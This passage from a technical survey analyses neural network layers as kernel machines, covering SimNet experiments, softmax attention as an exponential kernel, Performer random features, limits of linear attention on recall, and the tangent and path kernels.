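| SimNet, p = 2, learned similarity weights | 400 | 77.1% |
| SimNet, p = 1, learned similarity weights | 400 | 76.8% |
| Same, with a random start | 400 | 74.4% |
| ConvNet | 6,400 | 76.2% |
| Coates, Ng and Lee | 3,200 | 78.3% |

The 400-template SimNet has 43,200 template entries, 43,200 similarity weights and 16,000 offsets, for a total of 102,400 parameters, less than a ninth as many as the ConvNet. With all similarity weights fixed at 1, the SimNet only matched the ConvNet. A SimNet with 100 templates and learned weights did considerably better than a larger one with 200 templates and fixed weights, so extra parameters don't explain the gain from learning the weights.

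Cohen and Shashua take this as evidence for the practical value of going beyond kernel machines. It is good evidence that learned weights help, but the weighted layer with p = 2 is still a kernel machine, on the pixel values and their squares. The most accurate network in the table also counts against their conclusion, because its features were fixed before any labels were used, so it is a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. When Cohen and Shashua then trained its templates with labels, accuracy didn't improve.

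Another weakness of the comparison with the ConvNet is that only the SimNet had pre-training. Before using any labels, Cohen and Shashua fitted a mixture of generalised Gaussian distributions to the patches. The logarithm of each component's density is, up to a constant, −Σ uᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|^p, so its centre gives a template and its scales give that template's similarity weights. With the random start shown in the table instead of pre-training, the 400-template network with p = 1 scored 2.4 points lower, below the largest ConvNet, and networks with 50 or 100 templates didn't converge.

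The SimNet also received "whitened" patches, transformed so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This matters less, because Cohen and Shashua also tried whitening on the ConvNet and saw no benefit. A more serious problem is that every score comes from the same cross-validation they used to choose settings such as the penalty on the weights. Such scores tend to be somewhat optimistic, and a lead of 0.9 points is small. The saving in parameters is a more reliable result, but it comes from learned weights, pre-training and whitening combined.

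### The 2015 experiments

Cohen and colleagues then built deeper networks and reported test scores. They made whitening a trainable linear layer before each similarity layer, and again used pre-training. They compared a two-layer SimNet, with p = 2 and layers of 32 and 64 templates, with a small ConvNet included with Caffe, a software toolkit for neural networks. CIFAR-100 is a harder set of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 100 categories.

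| Test set | Two-layer SimNet | Caffe ConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 52.4% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 94.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the SimNet had 64,600 parameters and needed 14.2 million arithmetic operations per image, while the ConvNet had 145,600 parameters and needed 24.8 million operations. Cohen and colleagues chose the SimNet's training settings by cross-validation on CIFAR-10 but left the ConvNet's at Caffe's defaults. The SimNet's lead was largest on CIFAR-10, and the two networks tied on SVHN. The researchers attribute the tie to overfitting, which they think causes most of the errors on such an easy task, so a more expressive network gains nothing. The unequal tuning could also explain part of the pattern across datasets.

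The lead disappeared at larger scale. A three-layer SimNet with 192 templates per layer reached 92.18% on CIFAR-10, against 92.75% for the best ConvNet in their comparison, an all-convolutional network. When they shrank the SimNet and another ConvNet, Network in Network, to 10 channels per layer and about 5,000 parameters each, the SimNet reached 76.8%, against 72.3% for Network in Network. That fits their view that expressive units matter most when there are few of them, although again only one of the two networks was pre-trained. They counted the savings in arithmetic and didn't compare running times. Their own code was much slower than Caffe's highly optimised convolutions.

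### What became of distance-based layers

SimNets did not replace ConvNets, and their designers turned to theory. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) analyses convolutional arithmetic circuits, networks that alternate weighted sums with products. Long products easily overflow or underflow a computer's number range, so the paper proposes computing their logarithms with a SimNet. The averaged logarithms that worked best in 2014 are a small case of this, because adding the logarithms of the patches' kernel sums is equivalent to multiplying the sums. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) uses "SimNets" as another name for the circuits, and presents the existing mathematical tools for studying them as their main advantage.

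Later work used distance units for other reasons. *AdderNet* (2019) replaces the inner product in convolutions with −Σ|xᵢ − zᵢ|, the SimNet unit with p = 1 and equal weights, because it requires additions instead of multiplications. No exponential or log-mean-exp follows, so the derivation of a kernel sum doesn't carry over. The outputs are never positive, and a normalisation step has to re-centre them. *Secure and Efficient $L^p$-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025) considers these layers for computations in which two parties keep their data secret from each other.

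More recent work has often put the distance in the output layer. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) gives each class one learned vector and makes the class's probability proportional to an inverse power of the Euclidean distance between that vector and the last hidden layer's output. An inverse power of distance isn't a kernel, because it is infinite when the two points coincide. The predicted class is still the one with the nearest vector, so the boundaries in that layer are flat, as they are with an ordinary linear output. Training does differ, however. The loss can approach zero with vectors of finite length, and the learned vectors end up resembling the hidden values of their classes, which makes them easier to interpret. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends the method to other distances and tests them on image and language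 tasks as replacements for the inner product, which is still the conventional choice.

*Deep Learning 2.0* (2024) proposes a unit that divides the squared inner product by the squared distance, (x·z)²/(|x − z|² + ε), where ε is a small positive constant. The numerator is a polynomial kernel that dates from the start of this subject. The other factor, 1/(|x − z|² + ε), is a kernel by Schoenberg's theorem, because the derivatives of 1/(s + ε) alternate in sign, where s is the squared distance. A product of kernels is a kernel, so a single layer of these units with a linear output is a reduced kernel machine in sense 1, whose coefficients can be positive or negative.

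## Softmax attention as an exponential kernel with learned projections

The exponential kernel is far more common in attention layers than it ever was in SimNets. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens, the words or word pieces of a text, in a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each token is a vector x. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses three learned matrices to turn a token into a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. Queries and keys have d coordinates, usually far fewer than x. For a token with query q, the head returns a weighted average of the values in the text,

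o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ_l exp(q·k_l/√d).

For example, suppose d = 1 and the keys 1 and −1 have values 10 and 0. A query of 1 gives the first key a weight of e/(e + 1/e), or about 0.88, so the output is about 8.8.

### A ratio of two kernel sums

Hold the keys and values fixed and let q vary. The function K(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d) is the exponential kernel with β = 1/√d. With ψ as its feature map, coordinate c of the output is

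o_c(q) = Σⱼ v_jc K(q, kⱼ) / Σⱼ K(q, kⱼ) = (w_c·ψ(q)) / (w₀·ψ(q)),

where w_c = Σ v_jc ψ(kⱼ) and w₀ = Σ ψ(kⱼ). The keys serve as templates and the values as coefficients, which can be negative. Both come from the text that the network is reading, whereas a SimNet's templates and offsets are fixed after training. If every value equals its key, the output is the slope of the SimNet output with zero offsets.

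The ratio itself can lie outside the kernel's function space. In the example it is 10/(1 + exp(−2q)), whose power series around zero converges only for |q| < π/2, so it is outside for the same reason as the averaged logarithm in the pooled SimNet. Decisions are simpler. The denominator is positive, so o_c exceeds a threshold t exactly when

Σⱼ (v_jc − t) K(q, kⱼ) > 0.

This is the decision rule of a reduced kernel machine with coefficients v_jc − t. With two heads, clearing both denominators gives products of kernel values instead.

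In *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms*, Serret and Grigori (2026) use the ratio to save memory. A model normally stores the key and value of every earlier token. Serret and Grigori instead choose a smaller set of keys and replace w₀ and each w_c with their projections onto the span of those keys' feature vectors. At 25% compression, their best method kept 87.1% of the uncompressed model's score on a benchmark of long texts. However, a smaller error in the attention output didn't always mean a better score.

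Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, describe attention as a kernel smoother, which estimates the value at a query by averaging stored values, with more weight on those at points more similar to the query. Unlike an SVM, a smoother doesn't fit coefficients. Its similarity matrix also doesn't have to be positive semidefinite, because the average makes sense whenever the weights are non-negative. Tsai and colleagues note that their "kernels" may be neither symmetric nor positive semidefinite. In their experiments, the plain inner product q·k failed to converge even with W_Q = W_K, which makes it a valid kernel on tokens, and they attribute the failure to its negative values.

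### What the projections change

As a function of two tokens, the score is exp(xᵀWx′), where W = W_QᵀW_K/√d. This need not be symmetric. Take tokens with two coordinates, d = 1, W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (0, 1), so that

W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

The score from token (1, 0) to token (0, 1) is then e, or about 2.72, but the score in the other direction is 1. A kernel has to be symmetric, so this score isn't a kernel.

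Symmetry isn't sufficient either. With one coordinate, W_Q = 1 and W_K = −1, the score is exp(−xx′). Its table on the tokens 1 and −1 is

| | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| −1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |

The eigenvalues are about 3.09 and −2.35, so the table isn't positive semidefinite. Each token is more similar to its opposite than to itself, which can't happen when similarity is an inner product of a single feature map.

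The score exp(xᵀWx′) is a kernel on all vectors exactly when W is symmetric and positive semidefinite. In that case W = MᵀM for some matrix M, and the score is exp(Mx·Mx′). If some x has xᵀWx = s < 0, the score is not a kernel, because the 2×2 table of scores for x and −x has the negative eigenvalue exp(s) − exp(−s).

Trained heads are nearly always of the second type. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) examines all 9,512 heads of fourteen models. In every one, the symmetric part of W has 2d nonzero eigenvalues, and exactly half of them are negative. The reason is algebraic:

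(W_Q x)·(W_K x) = ¼|W_Q x + W_K x|² − ¼|W_Q x − W_K x|².

The right-hand side contains d squares with a plus sign and d with a minus sign. Unless the rows of the two matrices happen to be linearly dependent, this gives d positive and d negative eigenvalues.

So the score isn't a kernel on tokens, although exp(q·k/√d) is one on the projected vectors. But this is a statement about a function of two tokens. With the rest of the text held fixed, the head is a function of one token, and

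exp(xᵀWx′) = exp(x·(Wx′)).

The right-hand side is the exponential kernel with β = 1, evaluated at x and the stored point Wx′. The numerator and denominator of every head are therefore sums of one fixed kernel for any W. For W = −1, the stored points are the negated tokens, just as they were negated templates for a unit with negative β. Training W changes the stored point that each token maps to.

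### Whether the asymmetry matters

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found that the symmetry of W depends on the training task. Models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides learn a fairly symmetric W, while models that predict the next word learn a W with almost no symmetry. Starting the fill-in models with a symmetric W lowered the final loss in five of six comparisons and raised it slightly in the sixth, which used a 12-layer model trained on online comments.

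Tsai and colleagues tested a stronger restriction, setting W_Q = W_K, which makes the score for word content a valid kernel. Translation quality went from 33.98 to 33.78 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), and a language model's perplexity, where lower is better, went from 24.10 to 24.01. The language model's separate score for word positions stayed asymmetric, so the perplexity comparison isn't a clean test. But a version with valid kernels for both content and position reached 34.71 BLEU and a perplexity of 24.28. At that scale, at least, a Transformer worked about as well without an asymmetric similarity.

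Once a network has learned to use the asymmetry, however, removing it can do damage. Some heads perform induction, which means they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. To do this, they must tell "after" from "before". *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that making the scores symmetric in relative position destroys induction in exactly the heads its analysis had flagged, although in GPT-2 the same structure seemed to have no function.

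### Two feature maps instead of one

Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, keep the kernel language by giving each token two feature vectors, one for its role as a query and one for its role as a key. For attention these can be

Φ(x) = ψ(W_Q x) and Φ′(x′) = ψ(W_K x′),

where ψ lists the weighted monomials described earlier. Their product is exp(xᵀWx′) for every W. In the example with W = −1, the key-side vector of a token is its query-side vector with the signs of all odd-degree features flipped.

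The general definition uses a pair of Banach spaces, which are complete vector spaces with a norm but not necessarily an inner product. A bilinear pairing takes one vector from each feature space and returns a number. One function space contains the functions x ↦ ⟨Φ(x), v⟩ for vectors v on the key side, and the other contains the functions x′ ↦ ⟨u, Φ′(x′)⟩ for vectors u on the query side. Each space has a reproducing property. Pairing a function f on the query side with κ(x, ·), the score with its first argument fixed at x, gives f(x). The same holds with the roles exchanged.

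In attention, the query and key feature maps can both map tokens into the Hilbert space of the exponential kernel, but they are different maps, whereas a kernel on tokens would use a single one. A token's score with itself is therefore not a squared length, so it doesn't limit the token's scores with others, and the scores don't define distances between tokens.

The representer theorem also becomes weaker. Its usual proof relies on orthogonality, which a Banach space may not have. Wright and Gonzalez prove a version for pairs of spaces, under some conditions, in which the derivative of the norm at the solution is a kernel sum. In a Hilbert space, that derivative is the solution divided by its norm, so the solution is also a kernel sum, as in the usual theorem. In a general Banach space, the derivative can be a nonlinear function of the solution, so the solution needn't be a kernel sum.

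The loss also stops being convex when both sides are learned. In the simplest case, the two sides are single numbers f and g, and the loss is (fg − 1)². It is 0 at f = g = 1 and at f = g = −1, but 1 at their midpoint, f = g = 0.

The two-space description also rules out very little. Any table of numbers over finite sets has one, with Φ(x) as the row for x and Φ′(x′) as the vector that selects the column for x′. Wright and Gonzalez prove a related result, that q·k can approximate any continuous function of x and x′ on closed, bounded sets if two-layer networks produce q and k. A single head with linear projections is more limited, since xᵀWx′ is linear in each token. Like the kernel that every network has, the two-space description is exact but gives little information about what the layer can learn.

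They also swapped other similarities into Transformers and measured translation quality:

| Similarity | German–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| exp(q·k/√d) | 30.41 | 35.11 |
| Gaussian | 30.32 | 35.57 |
| Quadratic, (q·k/√d + γ)² | 29.56 | 34.54 |
| Distance between q and k | 19.45 | 28.41 |

They suggest that the infinite number of features is partly responsible for the Transformer's performance, but the support for this is modest. The quadratic similarity has finitely many features and still scores within about a point of the exponential, and the choice of similarity made no clear difference on sentiment classification. The distance similarity did far worse at translation, but it gives more weight to keys that are further from the query, so the number of features isn't the obvious explanation.

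### Random features for the exponential kernel

A text of N tokens requires about N² kernel values per head. If a finite feature map φ satisfies φ(q)·φ(k) ≈ K(q, k), the numerator becomes

φ(q)·(Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)v_jc).

The sum in brackets doesn't involve q, so the head can compute it once or update it as each token arrives. As with the stored patterns of Hoover and colleagues, its size doesn't grow with N.

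The Performer, from Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, gets φ from random numbers. Let q and k absorb the √d, so that the kernel is exp(q·k). Draw m vectors ω₁, …, ω_m whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and set

φ_l(x) = exp(ω_l·x − |x|²/2)/√m.

The average of exp(ω·(q + k)) over standard Gaussian ω is exp(|q + k|²/2). Subtracting |q|²/2 and |k|²/2 in the exponent leaves q·k, so φ(q)·φ(k) equals exp(q·k) on average. The Performer's features are always positive. Earlier random features used sines and cosines, so their estimates can be negative, and their error grows sharply as the kernel value approaches zero, which made training unstable.

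The variance follows from the same formula with 2ω in place of ω. It is

(1/m) exp(2q·k) (exp(|q + k|²) − 1),

so the standard error relative to the true value is √((exp(|q + k|²) − 1)/m). When q = −k the estimate has no error at all. For other pairs the number of features grows exponentially with the squared length. For a standard error of 10%, it is:

| Length of q and k | q perpendicular to k | q equal to k |
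|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 172 |
| 1 | 639 | 5,360 |
| 1.5 | 8,900 | 810,000 |
| 2 | 298,000 | 889 million |

With d = 64, a length of 2 here corresponds to about 5.7 before scaling. The error in the attention output can be smaller than these figures because the numerator and denominator use the same random vectors. With a single key, the errors cancel completely. But the estimate is least accurate for large kernel values, and *Hybrid Random Features* (2021) points out that attention typically depends on a few large entries among many close to zero.

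Choromanski and colleagues also draw the ω's perpendicular to one another, which reduces the variance somewhat. When they copied a trained Transformer's weights into a Performer, accuracy first fell to 0.07 but recovered with further training, in a small fraction of the original number of steps. On a large set of books, the Performer matched the Transformer only if they redrew its random vectors periodically. On protein sequences, the Performer matched exact softmax. A version with ReLU features, which doesn't approximate the exponential kernel, was more accurate than either.

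Later work tried to reduce the variance. *Random Feature Attention* (2021) scales queries and keys to length 1, which caps |q + k|² at 4 but changes the attention function. Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues (2023) optimise the form of the positive features in *FAVOR#* and report variances at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times smaller.

Farzam, Mobahi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers*, address a different cause. In trained models, queries and keys vary much more in some directions than in others, while the Performer samples all directions equally. For Gaussian queries and keys with variance λ in some direction, they show that the best sampling variance in that direction is (1 + 2λ)/(1 − 2λ), which is 1.5 for λ = 0.1 and 9 for λ = 0.4. From λ = ½, the formula no longer gives a valid variance. Their method learns a matrix Σ and approximates exp(qᵀΣk) instead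 of the original kernel. In experiments with Gemma language models, the method narrowed the gap to exact attention, especially when training started from pretrained weights.

### Linear attention and exact recall

The ReLU result suggests replacing the exponential kernel with a convenient finite feature map and training the network that way from the start. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as linear attention. In its simplest form, the features are q and k themselves, there is no denominator, and the output is Σ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) identifies this as the first-order term of softmax attention's power series and notes that each further term requires storing more running sums.

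*Free Energy Mixer* (2026) proves that, if the scores are bounded, finitely many monomials can approximate a softmax head to any accuracy, but the number needed is too large to be practical. With d = 64 and scores between −5 and 5, stopping at degree 17 keeps every kernel value within 0.001 of its exact value, but there are about 10¹⁷ monomials up to that degree.

In some settings the first-order term is sufficient. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax and linear attention become similar on long inputs with centred Gaussian data. This is because multiplying a centred Gaussian density with covariance Λ by exp(q·k) only moves its mean to Λq, up to normalization. With many such keys, the softmax-weighted average key is close to Λq, which is linear in q. If the keys instead form two equal clusters centred at μ and −μ, each with identity covariance,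 the average becomes q + tanh(q·μ)μ, which no linear function of q can equal. For data from a mixture of two Gaussians, *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that softmax attention with two heads can reach the lowest possible error, while linear attention can't, however many heads or layers it has.

In language, the difference shows up in recall. If a text contains N unrelated key–value pairs and the model must later return the value for any given key, the N × N table of attention weights should be close to the identity matrix. With m features, the table has rank at most m, a limit that *MHLA* (2026) also confirms in trained models, so its total squared error from the identity is at least N − m. The exponential kernel's table on N distinct points always has full rank. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared one-layer models with equal numbers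 of parameters on this task. At 512 pairs, softmax attention was still perfect, while linear attention's accuracy had fallen to 34%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much this matters in practice. They trained models of about 340 million parameters with softmax attention and with four modern linear variants, which can also fade or correct what they have stored. They separately measured loss on tokens that complete a rare word pair seen earlier in the same text, about 1.7% of all tokens. The linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax's on these tokens, and between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher on the rest. When the pair's earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, the gap grew to 0.33 for the best variant, Kimi Delta Attention, and 0.46 for another, DeltaNet.

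Limited storage seems to be only part of the explanation. In synthetic tests, the number of pairs that linear attention could recall was about 1/32 of the number of entries in its running sums. Lindqvist and Orvieto used a similar ratio to predict that one layer of their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. When trained directly on the recall task with 4,096 pairs, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. Ordinary text apparently provides too weak a training signal for a linear model to learn this kind of recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context, the long-distance gap closed, though general language modelling got slightly worse. The softmax model in that comparison had only standard training, so the result doesn't show that the two architectures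 would perform equally if both were trained this way.

Developers of large models mostly combine linear and softmax attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes recent frontier deployments as hybrids, which mix linear layers either with a few softmax layers or with attention restricted to a window of recent tokens. Qwen3.5, for example, follows every three linear layers with one softmax layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the softmax layers in such models perform the lookup, while the linear layers help build the query.

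## Wide layers that barely move, and trained networks rewritten as kernel sums

The Performer draws random features to approximate a given kernel, whereas with a random ReLU layer we start with the features and work out which kernel they approximate.

### A random hidden layer

Draw the coordinates of n templates w₁, …, wₙ independently from a standard Gaussian, freeze them, and train only the output weights. The hidden layer is then a fixed feature map. With a convenient scaling, its kernel is

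Kₙ(x, x′) = (2/n) Σⱼ max(wⱼ·x, 0) max(wⱼ·x′, 0).

This is an average over units, so it approaches its expected value as n grows. Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ affects the two inner products. Let r be the length of that part, φ its angle from x, and θ the angle between x and x′. A unit is active on both inputs when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, so the expected value is

2|x||x′| · (1/2π) ∫ r³ exp(−r²/2) dr · ∫ cos φ cos(φ − θ) dφ.

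The integral over r is 2, and the integral over φ is ½[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]. The limit is therefore

K(x, x′) = (1/π)|x||x′| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, call this the arc-cosine kernel of degree 1. For two vectors of length 1, it equals 1 when they coincide, 0.61 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.32 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Units that return 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise give the kernel of degree 0, which is 1 − θ/π.

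The error at finite width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For an input of length 1, each term in Kₙ(x, x) has mean 1 and variance 5, so the standard error is √(5/n). The standard error is 0.22 for 100 units and 0.022 for 10,000.

Cho and Saul also apply the construction repeatedly, which gives the kernel of a deep network whose layers are all random. For perpendicular vectors of length 1, the kernel value rises from 0.32 with one level to 0.49 with two and 0.78 with six, so deeper kernels of this kind distinguish less between inputs. They tested SVMs with degrees 0 to 2 and up to six levels on two sets of synthetic images, one for telling wide rectangles from tall ones and the other for telling convex shapes from non-convex ones.

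| Classifier | Rectangles, error | Convex shapes, error |
|---|---|---|
| Arc-cosine SVMs, best to worst | 22.36–25.64% | 17.15–20.51% |
| Gaussian SVM | 24.04% | 19.13% |
| Deep belief net, an early deep network | 22.50% | 18.63% |

The best arc-cosine result is the lowest of many test errors, so it slightly overstates how well the kernel performs. Still, a kernel with no width to tune did about as well as the deep networks of the time on tasks where those networks had most clearly beaten SVMs.

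### Letting every weight move a little

Now train the hidden weights too, and write w for all the weights together. If they stay close to their starting values w₀, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in w − w₀, so it is a linear model with the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) as its feature vector. The corresponding kernel is the tangent kernel,

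Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w),

which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a valid kernel at any setting of the weights. The question is whether it stays the same during training.

Consider a network with n hidden ReLU units and inputs with d coordinates,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼ max(wⱼ·x/√d, 0),

where every aⱼ and every coordinate of wⱼ starts as a standard Gaussian number. Chen and colleagues' formula for its tangent kernel at infinite width can be split into two arc-cosine kernels:

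Θ(x, x′) = (1/2d) [K₁(x, x′) + (x·x′) K₀(x, x′)].

Here K₁ and K₀ have degrees 1 and 0. The K₁ term comes from the output weights and would remain even if the hidden layer were frozen. The other term comes from the hidden weights.

A rough estimate shows why the tangent kernel of a wide layer hardly changes during training. When the summed output of n units is divided by √n, its derivative with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√n. If every weight moves by about 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1, which is enough to fit ordinary labels. The kernel is an average over units that have each changed by only about 1/√n, so it changes by a similar amount. If the sum were divided by n instead, each weight would have to move by an amount of order 1, and the kernel would change however wide the layer was.

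Chen and colleagues state the conditions for a constant kernel more fully:

- The narrowest hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, while the training set stays the same size.
- The weights start as independent standard Gaussians, and the formula for each layer divides by the square root of the width.
- The output layer is linear.
- Each layer's function has bounded slope and two derivatives, a condition that ReLU fails at zero.

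Under these conditions, the network and a kernel machine with the initial tangent kernel follow the same equations during training, provided they start with the same output. With the SVM's loss and a penalty on the output weights, they converge to the same SVM. At finite width m, the bound on their difference shrinks like ln m/√m if the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 128 handwritten zeros and ones, a three-layer ReLU network with 10,000 units per layer followed the SVM closely throughout training, and wider networks followed it more closely.

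In this limit, the network is a kernel machine in sense 3, and the kernel exists before anyone sees the labels. It also satisfies sense 4, because the kernel method learns the same function from the same examples. Results about one can therefore transfer to the other. For instance, Chen and colleagues computed how much every pixel could change without altering a classification. For finite networks, a standard method guaranteed the same classification for changes of up to 0.0073 at width 1,000, but only 0.0003 at width one million. For the SVM that describes infinite width, the guarantee extended to 0.0080. Proofs about finite networks also compare the network with a kernel method. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, bounds the distance between a network trained on random examples and gradient descent in the tangent kernel's function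 space, at finite and infinite width.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use the common name "lazy learning" for both the frozen hidden layer and the one that barely moves. They point out that the frozen layer's kernel does not depend on the labels, and that the tangent kernel captures only weak feature learning. They consider feature learning central to explaining why trained networks perform better and need fewer examples. Some targets are also hard to learn efficiently with any fixed features.

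### A kernel that grows a hundredfold

The smallest network whose tangent kernel changes has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. Its gradient is (bx, ax), so its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′.

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, so the target slope is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights start at a = b = 0.1 and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They stay equal, so the slope s = ab obeys ds/dt = 2s(1 − s). The coefficient a² + b² grows from 0.02 to 2.

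| Time | Slope ab | Coefficient a² + b² | Slope if the kernel stayed at its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.99 | 0.10 |

With the initial kernel, the slope would reach 0.99 at time 230, whereas the network reaches it at 4.6. With any fixed coefficient c, the slope is 1 − 0.99 exp(−ct), which rises fastest at the beginning. The network's slope rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, so no fixed kernel describes the run, although every choice of c leads to the same final function.

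The same two-weight model can also be lazy. Starting at a = 10 and b = 0, the weights only have to move to about 10.0005 and 0.1, and the coefficient goes from 100 to 100.02. Whether training is lazy depends on how far the weights move relative to their starting size, and width is one way to keep that ratio small.

With one input coordinate, only the scale of the kernel can change. A second coordinate lets its shape change too. Take f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and let the label be x₁. If the weights start at a = 0.1 and b = (0, 0.1), the tangent kernel goes from

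0.01x₁x₁′ + 0.02x₂x₂′ to 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′.

In this small example of feature learning, the kernel starts out giving more weight to the irrelevant coordinate and ends up giving more weight to the relevant one. If the label had been x₂, the kernel would have continued to give more weight to x₂.

### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proposed a kernel that takes such changes into account. Under gradient flow, the weights move according to

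dw/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′(t) ∇f_t(xᵢ),

where f_t is the network at time t and Lᵢ′(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on training example i. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df_t(x)/dt = ∇f_t(x)·dw/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′(t) Θ_t(x, xᵢ).

Adding this up over training gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Θ_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

This equation is exact for any differentiable model, however narrow or deep. Domingos then defines the path kernel K(x, x′) = ∫ Θ_t(x, x′) dt, and multiplies and divides each term by it. The result is

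f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ = −∫ Lᵢ′(t) Θ_t(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Θ_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

Rewritten as a kernel sum, the trained network looks like a kernel machine with one stored point per training example. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples. He also argues that the result casts doubt on whether deep learning discovers new representations, since the features are gradients of a function fixed in advance.

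In the two-weight model, training until time 5 gives a path kernel K(x, 1) = 5.40x and a coefficient of 0.183. Their product is 0.986x, and adding the initial output 0.01x gives the trained function. Training until time 10 barely changes that function, but the path kernel grows to 15.4x and the coefficient drops to 0.064. The split between kernel and coefficient therefore depends partly on when training stops.

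### What is wrong with the coefficients

The coefficient aᵢ depends on x, as does the initial output f₀(x). Domingos acknowledges both in a remark after the theorem. This difference from an ordinary kernel machine removes most of the content of the claim, though he regards it as minor. If coefficients may depend on the input, one can fit any function f with a single stored point and almost any kernel by setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) wherever the kernel isn't zero. Without some restriction on the coefficients, path-kernel models clearly form a wider class than kernel machines, though *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) describes the question as still under discussion.

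The dependence matters in practice because a training example influences the network at particular times. Suppose training has two stages, each lasting one unit of time. Test input A has tangent-kernel values of 1 and then 3 with some training example, while test input B has values of 3 and then 1, so both have a path-kernel value of 4. If the example's loss derivative is −1 in the first stage and −0.2 in the second, it adds 1.6 to the output at A and 3.2 to the output at B. Since the path-kernel values are equal, the example's coefficients for A and B have to differ.

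A weaker claim about the path kernel does hold. Use the whole history of gradients at x, from time 0 to T, as the feature vector of x. The inner product of two such histories is the path kernel, so it is a valid kernel. The change in the output is

f_T(x) − f₀(x) = ∫ ∇f_t(x)·(dw/dt) dt,

which is the inner product of that feature vector with the history of the weights' velocity. The change therefore belongs to the path kernel's function space. Its squared norm is at most ∫ |dw/dt|² dt, which under gradient flow equals the drop in the loss. In the two-weight model at time 5, the squared norm is 0.18 and the drop is 0.49.

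An ordinary kernel machine is a sum over training examples with constant coefficients, which requires a velocity of the form Σ cᵢ∇f_t(xᵢ), with the same cᵢ throughout training. The actual velocity has −Lᵢ′(t) in place of cᵢ, and these derivatives normally shrink as the network fits its examples.

The small norm doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound applies only to a kernel chosen before the labels are seen, but the path kernel depends on the labels through the training path. A network that has memorised random labels satisfies the same norm inequality as one that has learned something useful.

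### Making the coefficients constant

Chen and colleagues deal with the changing derivatives by moving their size into the kernel. They assume that each Lᵢ′ keeps the same sign throughout training. This is true of the SVM's hinge loss and of the logistic loss, which always push the output towards the correct label or leave it alone. It can fail for squared error, where the output can overshoot. Without a penalty on the weights, their kernel is

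K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ |Lᵢ′(t)| Θ_t(x, xᵢ) dt,

and each coefficient is 1 or −1, whatever the input. With a penalty on the output weights, the integral gives more weight to later times, and the contribution of the initial output fades as training continues.

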